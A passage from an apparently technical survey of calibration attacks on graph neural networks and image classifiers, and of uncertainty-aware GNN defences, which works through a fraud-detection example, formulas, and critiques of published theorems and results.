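The owner would need six payments to change the prediction, but only one to stop the automatic freeze. In the first study of calibration attacks on GNNs, Dang and colleagues give a similar example in which a fraudster's score falls from 99% to 60%. The company can no longer act on the alert automatically, so it responds later and spends more on reviews. A fraudster whose account already passes as legitimate can instead connect to trusted accounts to make the model more confident in its wrong prediction.

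### Origins in image classification

The idea comes from work on images. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes an attack that lowers a classifier's confidence in its correct predictions and raises it in its wrong ones, without changing the predicted class. When the attacker could see only the predicted classes of one ImageNet classifier, its accuracy stayed at 76.01% while its Brier score rose from 0.336 to 0.656. When the attacker had full access to another classifier, wrong predictions made up almost all of the 20% with the highest confidence after the attack. The attacker needs to know which predictions are wrong, but a second accurate model could replace the true labels.

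These attacks can work with smaller changes than ordinary attacks because they do not have to move an image across the boundary between two classes. They can also partly succeed, since each wrong prediction that becomes more confident than a correct one adds to the damage.

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) distinguish four forms of attack in *Calibration Attacks*. An underconfidence attack lowers confidence in every prediction, and an overconfidence attack raises it. A maximum miscalibration attack lowers confidence in correct predictions and raises it in wrong ones, as Galil and El-Yaniv did, and a random attack moves each confidence to an arbitrary value. Attack detectors performed poorly on them. One detector separated ordinary attacked images from clean ones perfectly, with an AUROC of 100%, but its AUROC fell to 52%, barely better than guessing, for the overconfidence version of the same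 attack.

### Changing edges around one node

Dang and colleagues trained a GCN, fitted a calibrator to it and then altered the graph at test time. Their attacker has white-box access and so knows the model's gradients and confidence values. Few fraudsters would have this access, so the results describe a worst case. More realistically, the attacker can change only the target node's own edges. Even so, a few disagreeing neighbours can undo the local agreement that Hsu and colleagues linked to good calibration.

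If $p_k$ is the probability of the predicted class, the overconfidence attack minimises $1 - p_k$. For underconfidence, Dang and colleagues started from the objective used on images:

$$\min_{G'} \; \Big( p_k - \max_{j \neq k} p_j \Big)$$

This is the gap between the predicted class and the runner-up. The attack has to keep the predicted class the same in both cases.

### Why underconfidence is harder to induce

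An overconfidence attack moves a prediction away from the boundary between classes, so it rarely changes the predicted class. An underconfidence attack moves the prediction towards the boundary and must stop before crossing it. This is difficult when the attack changes edges, because an attacker can only add or remove whole edges.

Suppose the average of 0.45 for the account flagged as fraud with a confidence of 0.59 comes from only four accounts. One payment to an account with no disputes lowers the average to 0.36, and the model now predicts "legitimate". A payment to an account with a dispute share of 0.25 lowers the average only to 0.41, so the model still predicts fraud, but with a confidence of 0.52. The attacker therefore has to find a suitable account for the payment. When Dang and colleagues used the older objective, many attempts produced no usable change, mostly for predictions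 with a confidence of about 0.55.

The pattern is reversed for images. Obadinma and colleagues took predictions with about 90% confidence and tried to change that confidence by ten percentage points. On one dataset, lowering it took an average of 8.5 queries to the model, while raising it took 36.5. Pixel values can change in small steps, so an attacker can stop just before the class changes.

The gap objective has another weakness when there are more than two classes. It reaches its minimum as soon as the top two classes tie. With seven classes, that could happen at a confidence of 0.5, although the lowest possible confidence is 1/7, or 0.14. The objective also rewards raising the runner-up, which makes a change of class more likely. Dang and colleagues therefore minimise the distance from a uniform distribution over the $K$ classes, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

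$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log (K p_k)$$

This is zero only when all classes are equally likely. For the two-way tie it is still 1.25, so the attack can continue to lower it. The search favours edges that lower confidence and seem unlikely to change the predicted class, and it follows several altered graphs at once. If the class does change, the search tries to restore it.

### How far ECE can rise

If an attack succeeds completely on every node, all predictions have the same confidence and fall into one bin. ECE is then the gap between that confidence and the accuracy $a$. Confidence cannot exceed 1. It cannot fall below $1/K$ either, because the predicted class has the largest of $K$ probabilities that add up to one. The two ceilings are therefore

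$$\text{ECE}_{\text{under}} = a - \frac{1}{K}, \qquad \text{ECE}_{\text{over}} = 1 - a$$

For a model with 85% accuracy and seven classes, as in Cora, total underconfidence gives an ECE of 0.71 and total overconfidence gives 0.15. An attacker who knows which predictions are wrong can do more damage by combining the two aims. Correct predictions then have a gap of $1 - 1/K$ and wrong ones a gap of 1, which gives the limit proved by Obadinma and colleagues:

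$$a\Big(1 - \frac{1}{K}\Big) + (1 - a) = 1 - \frac{a}{K}$$

In the example this is 0.88.

Higher accuracy thus raises the ceiling for an underconfidence attack and lowers it for an overconfidence attack. For instance, kernel-complexity edge removal raised accuracy on the attacked Cora graph from 53.1% to 83.0%, which raises the underconfidence ceiling from 0.39 to 0.69 and lowers the overconfidence ceiling from 0.47 to 0.17.

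Dang and colleagues reach a different conclusion. Their Theorem 4.1 agrees on underconfidence but gives the ECE under total overconfidence as

$$\frac{(K-2)\,a + 1}{K}$$

With more than two classes, this rises with accuracy. The table compares it with the two ceilings for seven classes.

| Accuracy | Underconfidence ceiling | Overconfidence ceiling | Overconfidence in Theorem 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
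| 70% | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| 85% | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| 95% | 0.81 | 0.05 | 0.82 |
| 100% | 0.86 | 0 | 0.86 |

The last row shows that the theorem is wrong. A classifier that is always right and always 100% confident is perfectly calibrated.

### The error in the proof

The proof uses class-wise ECE, a measure that Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Beyond temperature scaling*. For each class, it groups all predictions into bins by the probability they give to that class. In each bin, it compares the average probability with the share of cases that truly belong to the class. It then averages the results over the classes.

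Under total overconfidence, each class $k$ has only two bins. One holds the nodes that the model assigns to class $k$, with a probability of 1, and its error comes from nodes that belong elsewhere. The other holds all remaining nodes, with a probability of 0, and its error comes from members of class $k$ that the model missed. Each wrong prediction therefore counts twice, once under the class the model chose and once under the true class. The class-wise ECE is

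$$\frac{2(1-a)}{K}$$

For 85% accuracy and seven classes, this is 0.04, compared with 0.75 in the theorem. The proof defines accuracy in the zero-probability bin as the share of nodes that belong to class $k$, but then counts nodes correctly assigned to other classes. The model correctly gives these nodes zero probability of belonging to class $k$, so they should add no error.

The underconfidence result is correct for ordinary ECE but not for the class-wise version in the proof. If the model assigns every class a probability of $1/K$, class-wise ECE compares $1/K$ with the share of nodes in each class. When the classes are the same size, class-wise ECE is zero. A developer who checks only this metric could miss a complete loss of confidence.

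Dang and colleagues also conclude that both attacks do more damage when there are more classes. That holds for underconfidence. At 85% accuracy, the ceiling rises from 0.35 with two classes to 0.71 with seven and 0.84 with the 70 classes of CoraFull. The overconfidence ceiling, however, does not depend on the number of classes.

Measurements on images fit the corrected formula. Obadinma and colleagues attacked a 100-class classifier with 88.1% accuracy. The overconfidence attack raised its average confidence to 99.6% and its ECE to 0.124, close to the ceiling of 0.119. The underconfidence attack raised ECE to 0.540. They also note that overconfidence attacks would harm less accurate models more.

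### How well the attack worked on graphs

Dang and colleagues compared their underconfidence attack with random edge changes at the target node and an adapted version of an older gradient attack. An attack succeeds if it lowers confidence without changing the predicted class.

| Attack | Successful attempts | Average drop in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 100 of 100 | 0.24 |
| Adapted older attack | 76 of 100 | 0.29 |
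| New attack | 100 of 100 | 0.36 |

A drop of 0.36 would lower the confidence of a fraud alert from 97% to 61%. Random changes alone produced about two thirds of that drop, so an attacker may be able to cause much of the damage without access to the model's gradients. The perfect success rate for random changes is surprising, given how often changing a single edge changed the predicted class in other tests. Dang and colleagues call this success rate nominal.

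The new attack's advantage over the older one may come entirely from failing less often. If the average counts the older attack's 24 failed attempts as zeros, its 76 successful attempts lowered confidence by 0.38 on average, slightly more than the new attack did.

### Calibrators under attack

The next table shows ECE in percent for GCNs with different calibrators after the older underconfidence attack and after the full new attack.

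| Calibrator | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 4.8 → 8.9 | 6.5 → 10.0 | 7.4 → 13.5 |
| CaGCN | 5.2 → 10.8 | 4.1 → 11.3 | 5.2 → 15.2 |
| GATS | 5.4 → 12.5 | 5.6 → 11.6 | 6.5 → 15.1 |
| GETS | 3.4 → 6.6 | 4.3 → 7.1 | 5.4 → 12.0 |
| DCGC | 2.8 → 2.8 | 6.0 → 5.8 | 6.2 → 6.5 |

On Pubmed, the new attack nearly doubled ECE with temperature scaling but hardly changed it with DCGC, which reweights edges. When Dang and colleagues raised the attack budget from half the graph's average degree to twice the average, DCGC levelled off, while temperature scaling deteriorated the most. DCGC improved steadily with more calibration data, but CaGCN did best with little data and got worse as the set grew.

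Dang and colleagues recommend calibrators that use the graph. Their results support this for DCGC but not in general. CaGCN and GATS also use the graph, and both ended with a higher ECE than temperature scaling on all three graphs. Both methods set each node's temperature from its neighbourhood, which the attacker changes. DCGC may do better because it can give an added edge little weight, though the experiments do not test this explanation.

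The evidence for DCGC is also weaker than it appears in the table. In a separate experiment, Dang and colleagues report an ECE of 4.7% for DCGC on Cora without any attack. If the two models were comparable, the underconfidence attack improved calibration, which could happen if DCGC had made the model overconfident. A steady ECE therefore doesn't prove that confidence stayed the same. An attacker could also tailor an attack to DCGC's edge weights, and tailored attacks defeated many of the accuracy-focused defences.

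The ECE values are far below the ceiling of about 0.7 for Cora. They are also too low for an average drop of 0.36 across all test nodes, which would raise an initially well-calibrated model's ECE above 0.3. Attacks on only some of the test nodes, or with smaller budgets, would explain the difference. On two much larger graphs, no calibrator's ECE rose above 3%. This may be partly because a few edges change an average less when a node has hundreds of neighbours.

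### When an overconfidence attack lowers ECE

Dang and colleagues tested the overconfidence attack with five calibrators on four graphs. ECE usually rose, but it fell in six of the 20 combinations. The largest fall was on Pubmed with CaGCN, from 13.0% to 8.8%. In these six cases, the models were probably still underconfident after calibration, so the attack moved their confidence closer to their accuracy.

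*Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) reports a more extreme case in images. Raising the confidence of an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier cut its calibration error from 9.03% to 0.91%.

An attack can lower ECE and still do harm. Suppose a model classifies 1,000 accounts with 85% accuracy and 72% confidence in every prediction, and a company acts without review on predictions above 95% confidence. An attack that raises every confidence to 96% reduces ECE from 0.13 to 0.11, but the company now acts on all 150 errors without review.

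The printed algorithm may also weaken the overconfidence attack. It compares the current prediction with the true class, although the stated aim is to preserve the original prediction. If implemented as printed, it would push a wrong prediction towards the true class instead of raising confidence in the wrong one.

### Robust and fair models

The main experiments did not include robust or fair GNNs, but even a defence that fully protects the prediction can leave the confidence open to attack. In the example of the frozen account, the earlier similarity filter allows a maximum difference of 0.4 between dispute shares, so it would remove the fraudster's payments to accounts with no disputes. The fraudster could instead pay accounts with a share of 0.5. These payments cannot change the prediction, because the average stays above 0.5 and the model predicts fraud whenever it is above 0.4. But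 two of them lower the confidence from 0.97 to 0.93, enough to prevent the automatic freeze.

Results on images differ on how much adversarial training helps. Galil and El-Yaniv found that it gave no significant protection. In tests by Emde and colleagues, an attack that lowered confidence raised the calibration error of an ordinary ImageNet classifier from 3.7% to 25.2%. The adversarially trained classifier had a higher error before the attack, 9.0%, but its error rose only to 13.5%.

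Obadinma and colleagues found a similar trade-off with the maximum miscalibration attack. On a dataset with 100 classes, ECE reached 0.64 with temperature scaling and 0.43 with adversarial training, which also reduced accuracy from 88% to 79%. Their defence, which moves low confidence values into a higher range, kept ECE to 0.22. It relies on the classifier being highly accurate and would make an inaccurate model more confident in its errors.

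A separate measure of uncertainty may not help either. *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (2020) tested models that output a distribution over class probabilities. Under attack, their uncertainty estimates no longer reliably indicated which predictions were wrong.

### Lowering confidence for one group

The attacker can also be the owner of the model. Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential Guardian*, describe a lender that wants to avoid serving certain applicants without openly rejecting them. It trains its model to be uncertain about them and then sends them through a slow review process. Their method, Mirage, uses ordinary training outside the chosen group. Inside the group, the training target for the true class is

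$$\varepsilon + \frac{1-\varepsilon}{K}$$

and the other classes share the rest equally. With two classes and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the target is 0.6, so the model still favours the right class but with little confidence.

Rabanser and colleagues tested Mirage on loan data. The target group was applicants under 35 with low credit scores who wanted a home improvement loan, and it made up 2.2% of the data. Accuracy within the group was 93.6% before the attack and 93.7% after it. Overall ECE rose only from 0.009 to 0.029, but the calibration error in the confidence bin containing the group was 0.11. An accuracy audit would miss this attack, as would an audit of the parity gap if the predictions stayed the same. Checking calibration by group would detect it if the auditor knew which group to examine.

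The proposed audit checks the calibration error in every confidence bin. The lender can use a cryptographic proof to show that it ran the actual model on the audit data, without revealing the model. The audit works only if the data include enough people from the affected group, and a high error could also have an innocent cause.

An outsider might achieve a similar effect by adding edges around members of one group. Neither study measures this, because Rabanser and colleagues did not test graphs, and Dang and colleagues report ECE for whole test sets rather than by sensitive attribute.

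### Bounds on the damage

Emde and colleagues also show how to calculate the worst possible calibration under attack. Their method starts from a certificate that limits how far each confidence can move while the class stays the same. The worst Brier score then follows directly: every correct prediction takes the lowest confidence allowed and every wrong one the highest. Suppose a model with 80% accuracy always has a confidence of 0.8, and an attack can move it by at most 0.1. The average squared difference between confidence and correctness is 0.16 without an attack and at most

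$$0.8 \times (1 - 0.7)^2 + 0.2 \times 0.9^2 = 0.234$$

The worst-case expected calibration error (ECE) is harder to find because predictions can move between confidence bins, so Emde and colleagues approximate it with a search. *CalCErt* (2026) gives upper bounds for each bin in medical image classification.

Both methods assume small changes in pixel values. A bound for GNNs would have to cover added and removed edges, which can change a node's confidence sharply when the node has few neighbours.

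## Message passing that carries uncertainty

Most structural attacks work because message passing gives a misleading neighbour as much weight as a genuine one. Some GNNs therefore estimate how uncertain each node or edge is and give uncertain neighbours less weight. This protects a prediction only if the model assigns high uncertainty to the neighbours an attacker adds.

The fraudster in the running example has a dispute share of 0.1, three trading partners with shares of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and eight new payments to accounts with no disputes. The table shows what happens if the company changes the weights in the average.

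| Weight of each old partner | Weight of each new neighbour | Average dispute share | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.20 | legitimate, 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.50 | fraud, 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.07 | legitimate, 0.91 |

In the second row, the eight accounts are new and have few payments on record, so the company gives them a tenth of the normal weight and gets the right answer. Any weight below 0.25 would also have worked. In the last row, the fraudster has paid long-established accounts, and the old partners have short records. Down-weighting then removes most of the evidence of fraud and makes the wrong prediction more confident than it was without a defence.

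### Noisy data and lack of knowledge

A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data. If the company has labelled 1,000 accounts just like a new one and half were fraudulent, the right fraud score is 0.5, and more labels will not change it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. If the company has never seen an account like the new one, the score may also be 0.5, but a few labels could change it a lot.

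A single probability cannot distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from conflicting evidence, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of evidence. Labelling more nodes can help only with epistemic uncertainty. An attack can raise aleatoric uncertainty by adding an edge between nodes of different classes, which creates conflicting signals, or epistemic uncertainty by giving a node features unlike those the model was trained on.

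### Evidence, belief and uncertainty

An evidential model keeps the two kinds apart by giving each class $k$ an amount of evidence $e_k \ge 0$ instead of a logit. The evidence works like a count of similar cases seen in training. Adding 1 to each amount gives the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how likely each possible set of class probabilities is:

$$\alpha_k = e_k + 1, \qquad S = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k$$

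The predicted probability $p_k$, the belief $b_k$ and the uncertainty $u$ are then

$$p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}, \qquad b_k = \frac{e_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}$$

The beliefs and the uncertainty add up to 1. With three classes and evidence of 8, 1 and 0, the parameters are 9, 2 and 1, so $S = 12$. The probabilities are 0.75, 0.17 and 0.08, and the uncertainty is 3/12, or 0.25.

| Evidence | Probabilities | Beliefs | Uncertainty |
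|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 1, 0 | 0.75, 0.17, 0.08 | 0.67, 0.08, 0 | 0.25 |
| 89, 19, 9 | 0.75, 0.17, 0.08 | 0.74, 0.16, 0.08 | 0.025 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 30, 30, 30 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.32, 0.32, 0.32 | 0.03 |

The last two rows have the same probabilities, but the model has no evidence in one and plenty of conflicting evidence in the other.

The first two rows both imply a 25% chance that the top class is wrong, but their uncertainty $u$ differs tenfold, so $u$ is not the chance of an error. ECE uses only the probabilities, so a model can have a low ECE and a useless $u$, or the reverse.

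### UAG

*Uncertainty-aware Attention Graph Neural Network for Defending Adversarial Attacks* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2020) presents an early design, UAG. UAG estimates two uncertainties for each node and uses them to weight messages in a separate GCN.

UAG measures model uncertainty by running a GCN several times, randomly switching off some edges and weights each time, and taking the variance of the predictions. If four runs give an account fraud probabilities of 1, 1, 0.6 and 0.6, the variance is 0.04. UAG measures data uncertainty by training another GCN to predict how many different labels occur within two steps of a node. Feng and colleagues chose this measure because attacks usually connect nodes with different labels, and because accuracy fell as the number of different labels nearby rose.

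Each uncertainty $U$ gives node $v$ a weight of

$$\text{Att}(v) = \exp(-\zeta\, U_v), \qquad \zeta = a \exp\big(-b \cdot \text{Range}(U)\big)$$

where the range is the distance between the first and third quartiles over all nodes. Feng and colleagues set $a = 15$ and $b = 2.5$. If the range is 0.1, an account with an uncertainty of 0.04 gets a weight of 0.63, and one with 0.2 gets 0.10. UAG takes the smaller of a node's two weights, and each edge then takes the smaller of the weights at its two ends.

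These edge weights do not have to sum to one, which may help calibration. If an account's own weight is 0.1, every message it receives shrinks to a tenth of its size or less, including the one from itself. In a layer without constant terms, a logit gap of 1.4 would shrink to 0.14, and confidence would drop from 0.80 to 0.53. Feng and colleagues did not measure ECE, so it is unknown whether the weights improve calibration in practice.

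The experiments tested UAG on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed against random edge additions, Metattack, and DICE, which deletes edges within classes and adds edges between them. The attack budgets varied and included changes to 20% of the edges. In the published plots, UAG was more accurate than a GCN, a GAT and RGCN, an earlier defence that represents each node by a Gaussian distribution. DICE is a favourable test for UAG because it raises the quantity that UAG uses as data uncertainty. An attacker who knew this could instead add edges to confident nodes whose labels already occur nearby.

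### Graph Posterior Network

Stadler, Charpentier and colleagues (2021), in *Graph Posterior Network*, pass evidence between nodes instead of weighting ordinary messages. Their model, GPN, works in three steps:

1. A neural network turns each node's own features into a short representation, without using any edges.
2. For each class, GPN estimates how densely the data fill the region around that representation. High density gives the node a lot of evidence for the class, and unfamiliar features give it almost none.
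3. GPN averages the evidence over the graph.

The third step is

$$e_{v,k}^{\text{agg}} = \sum_{u} \pi_{vu}\, e_{u,k}$$

where $e_{u,k}$ is node $u$'s own evidence for class $k$. The weight $\pi_{vu}$ is the share of time that a random walk spends at $u$ if it starts at $v$ and keeps jumping back there. Adding 1 to each total gives the Dirichlet parameters. GPN trains on the expected NLL, with a reward for spread-out distributions that discourages it from piling up evidence.

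Noisy features do little harm to GPN because they produce little evidence. On CoraML, a version of the Cora citation graph, Stadler and colleagues replaced individual nodes' features with Gaussian noise. GPN classified 82% of these nodes correctly, while four models based on GCNs managed 17% to 21%. GPN's accuracy fell by less than 5% when the noise affected 80% of all nodes, while the other models lost more than 50% when it affected only 20%. Only GPN stayed calibrated, as measured by ECE.

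This is good evidence about faulty data but weak evidence about attacks, since an attacker can choose familiar features. The results for edges are less encouraging. When Stadler and colleagues changed edges at random, aleatoric uncertainty rose for every model. GPN's average epistemic uncertainty stayed constant, because swapping neighbours leaves the average amount of evidence around a node about the same.

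An attacker can do better than chance. Suppose an account has no evidence of its own, its three trading partners each have 8 units of evidence for fraud, and all four accounts have equal weight. The owner then makes one payment to a well-known honest account with 80 units of evidence for "legitimate".

| | Evidence for fraud | Evidence for legitimate | Prediction | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
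| Before the payment | 6 | 0 | fraud, 0.88 | 0.25 |
| After the payment | 4.8 | 16 | legitimate, 0.75 | 0.09 |

The payment changes the prediction and cuts the uncertainty by almost two thirds. This happens because a node becomes more certain when its neighbours are more certain, a property that Stadler and colleagues intended and proved. The property is sensible when linked nodes are alike, but it lets one confident neighbour outweigh several uncertain ones.

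### HU-GNN

Choi, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Uncertainty-Aware Graph Neural Network*, present HU-GNN, which estimates uncertainty for single nodes, for communities of similar nodes and for the whole graph. Its starting value for each node is one minus the confidence of a classifier that sees only the node's features. The weight of neighbour $j$ in node $i$'s update is

$$m_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})\,\exp(-u_j)}{\sum_{k \in N(i)} \exp(s_{ik})\,\exp(-u_k)}$$

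where $s_{ij}$ is a learned score for the pair and $u_j$ is the neighbour's uncertainty, between 0 and 1. The model then updates each node's uncertainty from its average squared difference from its neighbours:

$$u_i = f_u\Big(\frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j \in N(i)} \|h_i - h_j\|^2\Big)$$

Here $f_u$ is a small network that turns the average into a number between 0 and 1. HU-GNN then groups the nodes into communities, averages the representations in each community and uses their spread as the community's uncertainty. A global node does the same for all the communities. The final prediction combines a node's own representation with those of its community and the global node, so the community can help when the node's direct neighbours are misleading.

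The formula limits how far uncertainty can reduce a neighbour's weight. With equal learned scores, a neighbour with the highest possible uncertainty keeps $e^{-1}$, or 37%, of the weight of a fully certain one. In the opening example, the eight new neighbours needed a weight below 25%. At 37%, the model still classifies the fraudster as legitimate, with a confidence of 0.59. The learned scores could lower the weight further, but the printed algorithm averages them with the uncertainty weights instead of multiplying the two. Averaging would raise the 37% to 60% here.

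Because the weights add up to one, raising every neighbour's uncertainty by the same amount does not change them. A node with only unreliable neighbours therefore gets the same update as one with only reliable neighbours, so this step does not lower its confidence.

Camouflage can also distort the uncertainty update. The fraudster's dispute share differs from those of the three old partners by 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, an average squared difference of 0.46. Adding eight neighbours with a share of 0 lowers that average to 0.13. If $f_u$ rises with the difference, as Choi and colleagues intend, the attack lowers the estimated uncertainty of the fraudster's account.

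### HU-GNN's accuracy and calibration

Choi and colleagues tested HU-GNN on Cora with 20% of the edges randomly rewired, with Metattack on 5% of the edges, and with a feature attack with a budget of 0.05. The table shows accuracy in percent. UnGSL is an earlier method that gives each node a single confidence score.

| Model | No change | Random rewiring | Metattack | Feature attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
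| GCN | 81.5 | 69.5 | 55.3 | 72.3 |
| GNNGuard | 83.9 | 77.8 | 74.3 | 76.2 |
| UnGSL | 83.6 | 79.5 | 78.0 | 77.3 |
| HU-GNN | 84.9 | 81.9 | 80.6 | 79.2 |

HU-GNN is the most accurate in every column, but it leads UnGSL by only 1.3 points on the unaltered graph and 1.9 to 2.6 points under the three disturbances. Metattack also did surprisingly large damage to the GCN, lowering its accuracy by 26 points with a 5% budget, whereas in the tests of kernel-complexity edge removal it lowered a GCN's accuracy by 31 points with a budget of up to 25%. Different training splits may explain some of this. Choi and colleagues do not describe an attack tailored to HU-GNN's uncertainty scores.

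The HU-GNN paper reports that the model lowers ECE by 20% to 35% compared with strong baselines, but gives no ECE under attack. The model's settings were chosen to minimise ECE on validation data, which may account for part of the gain. For comparison, temperature scaling alone cut a two-layer GCN's ECE on Cora by 64%.

The abstract promises "rigorous uncertainty-calibration guarantees", but the three theorems concern other properties:

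- The generalisation theorem assumes a bounded loss and gives an upper bound on expected error. The bound depends on how many neighbours a node effectively has after down-weighting.
- The convergence theorem assumes that small changes in the input cause limited changes in the features, and that the uncertainty update shrinks differences or at least does not enlarge them. It concludes that repeated updates settle on fixed values.
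- The theorem on graphs whose linked nodes differ assumes two classes, misleading direct neighbours and communities that capture nodes two steps away. If each of those nodes shares the target's class with probability $q > 0.5$, the chance of a wrong prediction is of the order of $(1-q)^k$ for $k$ such nodes.

None of them relates confidence to accuracy. Uncertainties can converge to values that are far too low, and a bound on errors does not limit the confidence assigned to those errors.

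Two of the arguments also have gaps. To illustrate convergence, Choi and colleagues use a rule that sets each node's uncertainty to its neighbours' average. Under this rule, two linked nodes with uncertainties of 0.2 and 0.8 would swap values forever. To converge, the update has to shrink differences, not just avoid enlarging them. The other gap concerns $(1-q)^k$, which is the chance that all $k$ nodes mislead. With $q = 0.6$ and five independent nodes, that chance is 1%, but the chance that most of them mislead is 32%.

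HU-GNN has a calibration term in its training loss, $(\max(0,\, 0.1 - u_i))^2$, which penalises uncertainties below 0.1. This term uses neither the true labels nor the class probabilities. Another term rewards low uncertainty on correctly classified training nodes, and with the recommended weights its effect on those nodes is at least 15 times as strong. HU-GNN can adjust the calibration term's weight during training according to measured ECE, so its low ECE results from tuning that may not carry over to an attacked graph.

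### Moment propagation

Chernikova, Laber and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness and Generalization in Uncertainty-Aware Message Passing Neural Networks*, do not down-weight any neighbours. They assume that each feature contains Gaussian noise, such as measurement error, and calculate how much of it reaches the logits. For one feature with means $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ over all nodes, a round of message passing with weights $A$ gives

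$$\mu' = A\mu, \qquad \Sigma' = A\,\Sigma\, A^\top$$

Multiplying by the layer's learned weights changes the mean and covariance in a similar way. These steps are exact, but nonlinear functions require an approximation, such as replacing each function with a straight line or a parabola near the mean.

The resulting certificate covers changes to features. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the prediction stays correct if the combined size of the changes, measured as the length of a vector, is below

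$$\min_{y \neq y^*} \frac{\mu_y - \sigma_y\sqrt{(1-\delta_y)/\delta_y}}{\sqrt{2}\,C}$$

Here $\mu_y$ and $\sigma_y$ are the mean and standard deviation of the gap between the logits of the true class $y^*$ and class $y$, $\delta_y$ is the share of $\delta$ assigned to class $y$, and $C$ is the network's Lipschitz constant. Chernikova and colleagues set $\delta = 0.05$ and divide it equally among the classes.

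Suppose each dispute share in the running example has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. Before the attack, the average covers four accounts, so its standard deviation is 0.05. The model multiplies the average by 7, so the logit gap of 1.4 has a standard deviation of 0.35. With two classes, the square root is 6.2, and 6.2 × 0.35 = 2.17 is more than 1.4, so the correct prediction gets no certificate.

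After the eight payments, the gap is again 1.4, now in favour of "legitimate". But the average covers twelve accounts, so more noise cancels out and the gap's standard deviation drops to 0.20. If the company uses the predicted class in place of the unknown true one, the wrong prediction gets a certificate against feature changes of up to about 0.05. The method treats the edges as fixed and correct, so adding edges makes the model look more certain. *Uncertainty Estimation on Graphs with Structure Informed Stochastic Partial Differential Equations* instead adds noise to message passing to reflect randomness in both the graph's structure and its labels.

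Chernikova and colleagues calculated certificates for correctly classified nodes rather than running attacks. They used synthetic graphs and seven real ones, with noise added to the features. On Cora, a three-layer GCN got certificates for 57% to 72% of these nodes, depending on its nonlinear function. The average over all graphs and models was between 49% and 56%. Randomised smoothing, an older method that classifies many noisy copies of the input, certified 99%, but it took about 574 seconds on the small graphs, compared with 2 to 27 seconds for moment propagation.

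The share is low partly because the certificate must hold for any distribution with the given mean and variance. If the logit gap before the attack were Gaussian, noise alone would change the prediction about 3 times in 100,000, yet that prediction gets no certificate. The approximations also introduce errors in the other direction, so a certificate is only as reliable as the estimated mean and variance.

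The method could be more useful for calibration than the published results show, because they don't include ECE. If the logit gap is 1.4 with a standard deviation of 2, averaging the softmax over the noise would lower confidence from 0.80 to about 0.7. This would correct for noisy features but not for the fraudster's payments, because they reduce the calculated noise.

### Evidential models under attack

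*Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* tested four Dirichlet-based models on images and on tables of measurements. GPN extends one of them, PostNet, to graphs. One test measured how well each model's uncertainty distinguished attacked images from clean ones, using the area under the precision-recall curve. Random guessing scores about 50% on this measure when half the images are attacked.

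On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, PostNet scored 63% for the smallest attacks and 31% for the largest. The lowest possible score is also about 31%, so under the largest attacks PostNet was more certain about almost every attacked image than about the clean ones. A company that sent only uncertain cases to an analyst would have missed nearly all of these attacks. On a machine's sensor readings, PostNet scored 37% for a moderate attack but 99% for the largest. Its density estimates could detect readings far outside the normal range, but not small, well-chosen changes.

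These attacks aimed only to change the predicted class, but others targeted the uncertainty estimates, much as calibration attacks target confidence. PostNet's score for telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones fell from 82% to 47% under a small attack of this kind and to 18% under a larger one. Training on attacked examples made the models more robust on either familiar or unfamiliar data, but rarely on both.

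The experiments did not include graphs. Message passing could help, because an attacker who changes one node's features leaves its neighbours' evidence intact. But it also lets an attacker influence a node through its edges, as the payment to the well-known account showed.

### Graphs where linked nodes differ

GPN assumes homophily, meaning that linked nodes tend to belong to the same class, which Stadler and colleagues list as a limitation. UAG treats varied labels nearby as a warning sign, and HU-GNN raises a node's uncertainty when its neighbours differ from it. Such differences are normal in a heterophilic graph, where most edges join nodes of different classes. For example, a fraudster who mostly receives money from victims has honest neighbours, but that is not a reason to trust the fraudster's account.

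Fuchsgruber, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Heterophilic Graphs Through the Lens of Information Theory*, explain the problem by tracking how much each layer reveals about a node's class. In a network without edges, a layer can only lose information about its input. In a GNN, a node also receives information from further away:

$$I(Y; Z^{(i+1)}) = I(Y; Z^{(i)}) - \Delta_{(-)} + \Delta_{(+)}$$

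$I(Y; Z^{(i)})$ is the information that the node's representation after layer $i$ carries about its class $Y$. $\Delta_{(-)}$ is the net loss of information about nodes already within reach. This loss can be negative, because neighbours can pass back information that the node had lost. $\Delta_{(+)}$ is the gain from nodes one step further out.

More distant nodes add little information when linked nodes are alike, but when linked nodes differ, each layer can contain information the others lack. An estimate based only on the last layer then misses some of that information. For example, an account with a dispute share of 0.9 and three neighbours at 0.1 has an average of 0.3, the same as an account whose own share and neighbours' shares are all 0.3. If the training data contain only accounts of the second type, the first looks familiar after averaging, but looking at its own share together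 with the average reveals that the combination is new.

Fuchsgruber and colleagues therefore combine the representations from all layers and measure how far each node is from its nearest neighbours in the combined space. The method works on a trained GNN without changing it. It gave the best epistemic uncertainty estimates on heterophilic graphs and matched earlier general-purpose methods on homophilic ones.

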